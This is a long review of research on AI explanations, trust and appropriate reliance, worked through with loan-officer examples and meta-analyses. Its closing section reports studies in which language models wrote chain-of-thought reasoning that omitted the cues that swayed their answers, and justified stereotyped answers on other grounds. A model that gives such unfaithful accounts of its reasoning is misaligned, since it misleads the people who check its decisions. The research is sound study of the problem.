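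Researchers call the possibility of reversing a decision "recourse", and some measure its fairness by comparing how far refused members of each group are from the threshold. The usual fairness measures don't capture this difference because they count both applicants as refused. A clearer letter would not help the second applicant. The bank would have to reconsider the 2 points it gives for each year at an address, or accept other evidence of reliability, such as a record of rent paid on time.

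## 2019 to 2026: from raising trust to appropriate reliance

Early research on AI advice mostly looked for ways to make people trust the advice and accept more of it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why this aim lost favor. AI systems took on harder tasks, where they make mistakes, so people who accept all their advice accept the mistakes too. A physician who would have diagnosed a cancer without help may miss it after wrong advice. It also matters whose interests the adviser serves. A financial adviser who earns a commission wants clients to accept advice without judging it, but people who build a system to improve their own decisions want to know when it is wrong. Finally, people and AI systems often make different mistakes, so together they could do better than either alone, but only if the people sometimes overrule the AI.

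Many researchers therefore adopted a different goal, appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Reliance is a behavior, so researchers can observe it directly, unlike trust. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best available.

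### Warranted and unwarranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) kept trust as a goal, but only "warranted" trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Suppose loan officers trust a model because its interface looks polished. The model may well be trustworthy, since companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models. The officers' trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse.

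This suggests a way to test how much of people's trust is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change the model's real ability (for instance, by impairing the model or replacing it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The husky experiment covered only half of this test because it included no good classifier.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The officers with the polished screen may happen to trust the model exactly as much as they should. But if the bank retrained the model on faulty records and kept the same screen, they would trust it just as much as before, because their trust comes from the screen.

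Jacovi and colleagues also want researchers to state the "contract", meaning what people are trusting a system to do. An officer might trust the loan model to predict repayment but not to treat ethnic groups alike. Trusting a model to be correct is also complicated, because a model that is often wrong can still be useful to someone who can predict its mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 90% of employees and 10% of self-employed people, and a bank's applicants are split equally between the two. The model is right only half the time, but an officer who knows this pattern can follow it for employees, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time.

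People can gain warranted trust in a model by examining its reasoning or its results. Judging the reasoning requires some prior idea of what good reasoning would be. An applicant can follow all four parameters of the loan model without being able to tell whether two points for each year at an address is sensible. For that applicant, evidence that the model's past predictions came true would be a better reason for trust than a clearer formula.

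Trust also requires that people have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust an AI on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This standard is demanding because participants in most experiments on AI advice risk only a few cents.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers often measured reliance by counting how many final answers agreed with right advice and how many disagreed with wrong advice. But someone who already had the same answer as the AI did not rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. They leave out every case in which the advice matched the first answer. For questions with two possible answers, this leaves two measures:

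- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people keep after wrong advice.

Someone who accepts all of an AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse. Ideally both scores would be 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

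They tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them. Half of the participants saw only the AI's advice, and the others also saw LIME's highlighting of the words that had influenced the advice.

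| | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations made participants more willing to accept correct advice, though the difference barely reached statistical significance. The explanations had no detectable effect on trust, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this benefit. Participants with more trust in the AI corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers.

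Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. This seems too confident, since their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 10 percentage points, as large as the rise in relative AI reliance. They also acknowledge that answering before seeing the advice may change how people treat it, because people tend to stick with an answer they have already given.

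*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same measures and found a trade-off. People who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

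### More right decisions, fewer errors caught

People can make better decisions without becoming better at judging advice. Suppose an AI advises a loan officer to approve or refuse each of 400 applications, and 300 of its recommendations are right. The bank then adds explanations to the officer's screen.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 255 of 300 (85%) | 276 of 300 (92%) |
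| Wrong advice rejected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Right decisions | 295 of 400 (73.75%) | 306 of 400 (76.5%) |

The officer makes 11 more right decisions but catches 10 fewer of the AI's errors. Accuracy rises because the AI's advice is right three times as often as it is wrong, so following one percentage point more of the right advice offsets a three-point drop in the share of wrong advice the officer rejects.

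Schemmer and colleagues' measures also require the officer's first answers. Suppose the officer was initially right in 180 of the 300 cases with right advice and in 50 of the 100 with wrong advice, and never changed an answer that the AI confirmed. Explanations then raise relative AI reliance from 75 of 120 (62.5%) to 96 of 120 (80%) and lower relative self-reliance from 40 of 50 (80%) to 30 of 50 (60%).

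Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The officer alone would have made 230 right decisions, and the AI alone 300. Together they made 295 before the officer got explanations, which fails the test, and 306 afterward, which passes it. But the officer had also become worse at catching errors. The definition suits a bank that wants as many right decisions as possible, but not a regulator who wants the officer to supervise the AI. Schemmer and colleagues grant that an ethical definition might differ.

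*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two problems that a single accuracy figure combines. People may follow advice too often or too rarely overall, or they may be unable to tell good advice from bad. In the example, explanations make the officer less likely to reject advice too often, but do not help the officer choose which advice to reject.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used the older measures, 10 used Schemmer and colleagues', and 2 used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence on people was harmful or beneficial. The choice of measure can change the result substantially. Before the explanations, the officer followed 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, which is 60% overreliance on the older measure. In 50 of those 60 cases, the officer had already made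 the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' measure counts only the 50 cases where the officer was initially right, and the officer changed 10 of those answers, so overreliance is 20%.

### Explanations and confidence scores

By 2020, many experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. The help made people more accurate, but letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate still.

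Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, though many did not pass the screening. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those in the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, so they could not earn it by always following the AI.

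Bansal and colleagues also compared explanations with a simpler form of help, the AI's confidence in its answer. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and its confidence, they reached 89%, better than either they or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, adding explanations to the confidence scores did not significantly improve accuracy either.

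This average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to be careful.

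They also tried giving people arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with uncertain advice, as intended, but did not significantly improve their final decisions. A person who doubts an answer still has to find a better one. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases a researcher had picked did not significantly help either, so poor explanations from software are unlikely to be the only reason for the disappointing results.

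### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, attribute the problem to how people use explanations. They argue that people usually avoid the effort of studying each explanation for faulty reasoning, although designers assume they will do so, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. The mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

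Medicine already had methods for interrupting such quick judgments, called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. There were six versions of the task:

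- no AI help
- a suggestion with an explanation, which estimated the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavor
- the same, with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- a suggestion and explanation that appeared only if the participant clicked a button
- a suggestion and explanation that appeared only after the participant had made a first decision
- a suggestion and explanation that appeared after a 30-second wait

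The last three are cognitive forcing functions. They significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two versions that showed the suggestion immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better without help.

Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. A company that chose the design users said they trusted most would therefore tend to pick one that made users more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

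The experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed, because every version with AI help included them. Waiting 30 seconds might have worked just as well if the AI had given only a suggestion. People who scored high on a standard personality scale for enjoyment of mental effort benefited most. If the same holds for loan officers, applicants whose officer enjoys mental effort would be better protected from the AI's errors.

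### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) dispute the idea that overreliance is an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. They propose that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of studying an explanation against those of simply accepting the AI's advice.

Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer. At that rate, if advice is wrong a quarter of the time, a check that catches every error is worth 3 cents on average. Many people would make that check if it took two seconds, but few would if it took two minutes. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much quicker.

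Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies of overreliance, in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money participants could earn. All three affected overreliance. In some conditions explanations reduced it, which is good evidence that their failure to do so in earlier studies was not inevitable.

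The account also fits several other experimental results. DARPA's program found that explanations improved people's performance only when a task was hard enough for them to need help. Highlighted words in a hotel review do not let anyone check whether the writer stayed at the hotel, and they did not help Schemmer and colleagues' participants reject wrong advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, a highlighted first sentence could make it easier to accept a wrong answer, because a reader might stop there and miss the negative ending. Someone who has already made a first decision, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, saves less effort by accepting the advice.

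The bonuses in Bansal and colleagues' study gave participants a good reason to look for the AI's errors, yet explanations were no more useful than confidence scores. Vasconcelos and colleagues could reply that the explanations did not make checking any easier. That may be right, but their account can easily be fitted to a result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers have to measure or control the effort of checking in advance, as the maze studies did.

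Mazes are unusually suitable for this because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A loan officer cannot see from an application whether the applicant will repay, even with an explanation that assigns −8 points to the debt ratio. But the officer could check something narrower, such as whether the debt ratio is correct. If the explanation linked to the debts behind the figure, the officer might notice within seconds that one is a car loan the applicant has already repaid.

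### Advice about used cars

In a more recent experiment, explanations raised accuracy without making people noticeably better at catching errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. All had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none did so professionally. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications, and was right 75% of the time according to three car experts. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation.

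| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right decisions | about 62% | about 65% |

Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as making the right final decision, and explanations improved reliance by that definition. The improvement came entirely from participants following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but this difference was not significant, and the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction. Because participants gave only one answer for each car, the percentages include cases where they would have given the same answer without the AI's advice.

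Despite this gain, participants in every version of the experiment would have been right more often if they had accepted every recommendation, since the AI was right 75% of the time. Across all versions, people overrode correct advice more than twice as often as they overrode wrong advice.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI reached its advice but gave no new evidence about the car. This is close to Vasconcelos and colleagues' point about the effort of checking. It also matches an experiment summarized in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), in which language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

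The experiment also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall advice. When the two conclusions agreed, participants who saw them followed more of the right advice (80.0%, compared with 70.8% when they were hidden) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the conclusions disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

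Participants had no good reason to be reassured when the AI's two conclusions agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Both conclusions also came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. A bank could create the same false reassurance by showing its officers two scores from models trained on the same faulty records.

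### The correlation between explainability and trust

These experiments suggest that trust is a poor measure of success, and explanations may not raise it much. Atf and Lewis chose their 90 studies, published between 2017 and 2024, from 1,305 search results. Their pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, which when squared means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

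Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that roughly 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their estimate of the spread, most of the true correlations lie between about zero and 0.4. A designer therefore cannot assume that a particular explanation will have the average effect, and in some settings it may have none.

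One likely reason is that the studies had little in common. Seventeen of the 90 were about data governance and ethics, 22 about transparency and reducing bias, and 18 about user interface design. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires and similar surveys. The other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these produced correlations that could be pooled. The paper also gives the main result as both 0.196 and 0.194, with very different test statistics, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

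The pooled figure also combines correlations that can mean different things. If researchers randomly give explanations to some participants, a correlation with trust suggests that the explanations affected trust. If they ask everyone to rate how understandable and how trustworthy a system seems, people who like the system may rate both highly.

It also does not show whether the trust was warranted. If half of the studies had used good systems and half bad ones, explanations that worked perfectly would have raised trust in the good systems and lowered it in the bad ones, and the average correlation could have been zero. A higher correlation would be a better result only if all the systems deserved more trust than people placed in them.

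### Who benefits from more trust

Companies that sell AI systems profit when trust increases sales, whether or not customers can judge the advice. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Trust enforcement may be more profitable for a seller, at least until the system's mistakes become obvious.

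For the people who use the advice, the effect of explanations depends on how often the advice is right. The loan officer who got explanations followed correct advice 7 percentage points more often and rejected wrong advice 10 points less often. This raised accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time. If it had been right only 55% of the time, the same change in behavior would have lowered accuracy from 64.75% to 64.1%. The officer benefits only if the AI is right more than about 59% of the time, and the officer's trust in the AI does not show whether it is.

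The bank gains 11 more right decisions in every 400, and may save time if its officers hesitate less. It would gain even more if they followed more right advice without missing more errors. But if it tracks only overall accuracy, it may not notice the additional missed errors.

Applicants also gain on average, but some lose. Because the officer follows correct advice more often, 21 applications that would have been decided wrongly are now decided correctly, but the officer gets 10 others wrong that they would have got right. Those 10 are among the cases the AI misjudges, such as an applicant whose file still lists a repaid car loan. For these applicants, an officer who questions the advice may be the last safeguard before an appeal. The bank could occasionally slip test applications with known errors into the officers' work and count how many they catch, to see whether explanations weaken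 that safeguard.

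## 2022 to 2026: pooled evidence on whether explanations improve decisions

By 2022, some experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions, and others had found no effect or even harm. Meta-analyses pool such results to estimate the average effect and how much the results vary. The average depends heavily on what researchers compare with AI advice that comes with an explanation.

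### Three baselines

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers on past applications whose outcomes it knows.

| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers without help | 70% |
| Officers with AI advice | 76% |
| Officers with AI advice and explanations | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% |

Researchers studying the same officers can correctly report different effects of explained advice, depending on what they compare it with. Explained advice yields a gain of 7 percentage points compared with no help, a gain of 1 point compared with unexplained advice, and a loss of 3 points compared with the better of human or AI alone.

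The comparison with no help mostly measures the value of the AI's advice, so the bank can use it to judge whether the AI is worth buying. Only the comparison with unexplained advice isolates the effect of the explanations. The comparison with the better of human or AI alone tests for what researchers call synergy, a better result than either could achieve separately. Without synergy, the bank might still keep its officers, because the law may require a human decision or because the officers notice things that the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

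Experiments use different tasks and scoring systems, so meta-analyses convert each result into a standardized mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. If the officers' individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 7 points is a difference of 0.7 and a gain of 1 point is 0.1.

### Explained and unexplained advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues made an early attempt to pool the evidence in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Across nine articles, they found a difference of 0.59 between explained advice and no help, but only 0.07 between explained and unexplained advice, which was not significant. With only 11 comparisons of explained and unexplained advice, the true average could have been anywhere from −0.15 to 0.30. They also counted confidence scores as explanations,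 which makes the result harder to interpret.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles. All the experiments used tasks with right and wrong answers. Different people received different kinds of help, so that practice could not be mistaken for an effect of the help. Haag excluded tests in which people predicted a model's output. About 4,600 participants were included in the comparison of explained advice with no help, and about 7,700 in the comparison of explained with unexplained advice.

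| Explained advice compared with | Standardized mean difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | yes |
| Unexplained advice | 0.09 | yes |
| Unexplained advice, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | no |
| Unexplained advice, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | yes |
| Unexplained advice, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | yes |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would have added about 1 point on average, and about half a point in the studies at low risk of bias.

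Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as whether it explained how it assigned people to groups and whether it excluded many participants from the analysis. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Without those four, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. In the comparison with no help, however, the effect was larger in studies at low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), so weaker studies did not always show larger effects.

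The figure of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.14, so a small benefit from explanations is possible. For a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, an improvement of half a percentage point would mean 500 more correct decisions. But the bank could not be sure of getting even that much, because results varied from study to study.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with unexplained advice, the estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, which is a little too strong because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could help or harm moderately. These experiments measured only how accurately people classified cases. Even if a counterfactual doesn't improve a loan officer's accuracy, it might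 still show an applicant what to change to get the loan.

Haag suggests that how well an explanation suits the task matters more. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it. It also couldn't examine how the AI's accuracy or people's trust affected the results, because most studies didn't report the necessary measures. Research on appropriate reliance had also shown that average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

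### The better of human or AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. Their evidence on this question is weaker than Haag's because they compared experiments that used explanations with other experiments that did not, and those experiments could differ in many other ways.

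Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
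|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI help | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI, and will often do so when the AI is right.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI help again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. That comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. Tasks and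 AI systems differed between the experiments, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Most of these experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis used outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after their decisions. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback.

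People who had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of human or AI alone, by 0.31. People who had both did better by an estimated 0.30, though this gain is uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Explanations and feedback might work together to help people spot bad advice. Suppose an officer sees several explanations that mention self-employment and learns each time that the advice was wrong. The officer can then watch for mentions of self-employment. Without feedback, those explanations might seem as convincing as any others.

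But the result is a correlation across different experiments, since none of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some people and not others. The estimate for explanations with feedback also depends on only four of the ten papers that gave feedback, according to the supplement by Berger and colleagues. One of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, deliberately used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People and an AI together can more easily outperform either alone when neither is far ahead, so the choice of tasks might explain some of the gain.

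Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adjusting for other features one at a time, including whether people or the AI did better alone, and the direction of the result stayed the same. But the adjustment for who did better alone treats an AI that is 2 points better than people the same as one that is 36 points better. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

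Even if feedback works in experiments, a bank may find it hard to provide. It learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. The bank could instead train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, though these would not include applicants it had refused.

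### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which explanations helped much more. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The AI scored each board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw similar scores, and some also saw heatmaps.

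| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective boards that people rejected and the share of faultless ones that they approved, so the few defective boards count as much as the many faultless ones. In standardized terms, the heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by roughly 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, far above Haag's average of 0.09, without slowing either group down.

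The factory result is good for nearly every purpose. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right advice, overruled more of its wrong advice and slightly outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. However, the AI's accuracy rates imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so the figures for wrong advice might be different if it had misjudged five other boards.

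The radiologists' result is more mixed. With heatmaps, they found no more lesions and overruled somewhat less of the wrong advice. They improved overall because they raised fewer false alarms, and the share of X-rays without lesions that they judged correctly rose from about 68% to 77%.

Whether radiologists with heatmaps outperformed the AI depends on the measure. Their balanced accuracy was higher (83.8% against 82.2%), but they were right about only 79% of the images, while the AI was right about 90%. The AI did well on the many clear X-rays but found only 71.4% of the lesions. A hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than an unnecessary scan would have good reason to prefer the radiologists. Everyone in both experiments had AI help, so the results don't show how much the AI itself contributed.

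The workers' experience is probably not the main reason for their success. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with laypeople recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the workers.

The task seems more important. A heatmap showed a worker one spot to check on the board, and the worker could compare it with a picture of a faultless board within seconds. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which explanations help when they make advice easier to check. A marked area on an X-ray also shows a radiologist where to look, but there is no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion to compare it with.

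Other medical studies have had less encouraging results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians often like heatmaps, but that the more rigorous studies often find no gain in accuracy beyond the AI's prediction. It adds that heatmaps may make clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that covers more than imaging, reports that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2.

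### What an explanation has to reveal

Suppose an AI advises a loan officer on 300 applications. Its advice is right for 95% of the 200 ordinary applications but 50% of the 100 unusual ones. The officer alone is right 70% of the time on both kinds.

| What the officer does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Always follows the advice | 190 + 50 = 240 of 300 (80%) |
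| Follows it only in ordinary cases | 190 + 70 = 260 of 300 (86.7%) |

An explanation that reveals which cases are unusual can help an officer make up to 20 more right decisions than always following the advice would. An explanation that looks equally convincing in usual and unusual cases can't improve on always following the advice. It might persuade a hesitant officer to follow the advice more often, but that could only raise the officer's total to the 240 right decisions that always following it would produce. Something similar may have happened in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, where explanations raised people's accuracy but left it well below the AI's.

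A note that the AI's training data included few applicants like this one could provide the useful information without describing the model's reasoning. This may be one reason why adding explanations to confidence scores helped so little in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation's value as the improvement it allows in a particular decision. The paper proves that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has all the model's inputs and knows how they relate to the outcome, because the explanation is calculated from those inputs and the model's prediction. Explanations can therefore help only because real people miss things in the information they have.

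Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the largest possible gain before running an experiment. If the AI were right 80% of the time in every kind of case and the officer 70%, the officer could do no better than always follow the AI, so an experiment with that task would find no benefit beyond that policy, however good the explanation. Researchers can compare the possible gain first with what people achieve unaided, then with what they achieve when they see the explanation. A poor result with the explanation would suggest that people had failed to use the information available to them.

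Ordinary applications matter so much because the officer is usually wrong when disagreeing with the AI about them. If the officer and the AI make mistakes independently, they will disagree about 64 ordinary applications, and the officer will be right about only 7. They will also disagree about 50 unusual ones, and the officer will be right about 35. An officer who can't tell the two kinds apart and always overrules the AI will be right in 42 of the 114 disagreements (37%).

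Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general rule for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the person keeps any answer the two share. Together they outperform either alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. In one of the paper's seven clinical datasets, radiologists reading knee scans were right in 202 of the 440 cases (46%) where they overruled the AI, and their overall final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. The person and AI together outperformed either alone in only three of the seven datasets. The datasets show how often people fail to pick the right cases to overrule, though they don't isolate the effect of explanations.

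A bank could also avoid asking officers to judge AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a method in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The simulation recombined decisions that people had made in earlier experiments. The method was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. The three worse results all came from a task with fake hotel reviews, on which people alone did little better than chance.

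The method takes more staff time, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. When the AI was wrong, the method's decisions were correct about 12 percentage points less often than those of people who received advice in the usual way, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. A regulator who wants officers to catch the AI's errors might therefore prefer the usual arrangement, even though it is less accurate on average.

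## 2023 to 2026: explanations written by language models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain an AI system's output in ordinary sentences, adapt the wording to the reader and answer follow-up questions. MYCIN built its explanations from the rules behind its advice, but a language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing the next word based on the words so far. Its explanations usually read well even when they are false.

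*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses "plausibility" for how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people, and "utility" for whether it helps them achieve a goal. A fluent paragraph is usually plausible, but its faithfulness and utility need separate tests, and the right test depends on what the language model is explaining.

### Describing, justifying and reasoning

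Suppose the bank keeps its four-parameter loan model and uses a language model to turn the attributions into a letter to the applicant. The letter might correctly state that the applicant's income lowered their score by 5 points compared with an average income. It might also falsely state that an average income would have brought approval, when an income of 50,000 would have raised the score only to 45. The bank can catch this mistake by comparing the letter with the formula.

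Now suppose the bank drops the formula and lets the language model decide on applications itself. If a loan officer asks why it refused someone, the refusal is already part of the text the model is continuing, so it will tend to produce reasons that suit a refusal, whether or not they influenced the decision. The bank no longer has a simple formula to check those reasons against.

The bank could instead have the model write out its reasoning before it decides, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the decision, unlike a justification written afterward. But it can be an incomplete explanation. The model still has access to the whole application when it writes the decision, and something in it can influence the outcome without appearing in the written reasoning.

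### What written reasoning leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, showed that the reasoning a model writes can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks, with cues that should not have mattered. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues drew the models toward wrong answers and lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote reasoning in support of those wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

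The researchers could reach this conclusion without knowing how the networks worked. If adding a cue changes a model's answer and nothing else is different, the cue caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. The same paper found that on questions designed to reveal social bias, models gave stereotypical answers and justified them on other grounds. However, the researchers chose cues that a model might well leave out, so their results don't show how often written reasoning omits something important in ordinary use.

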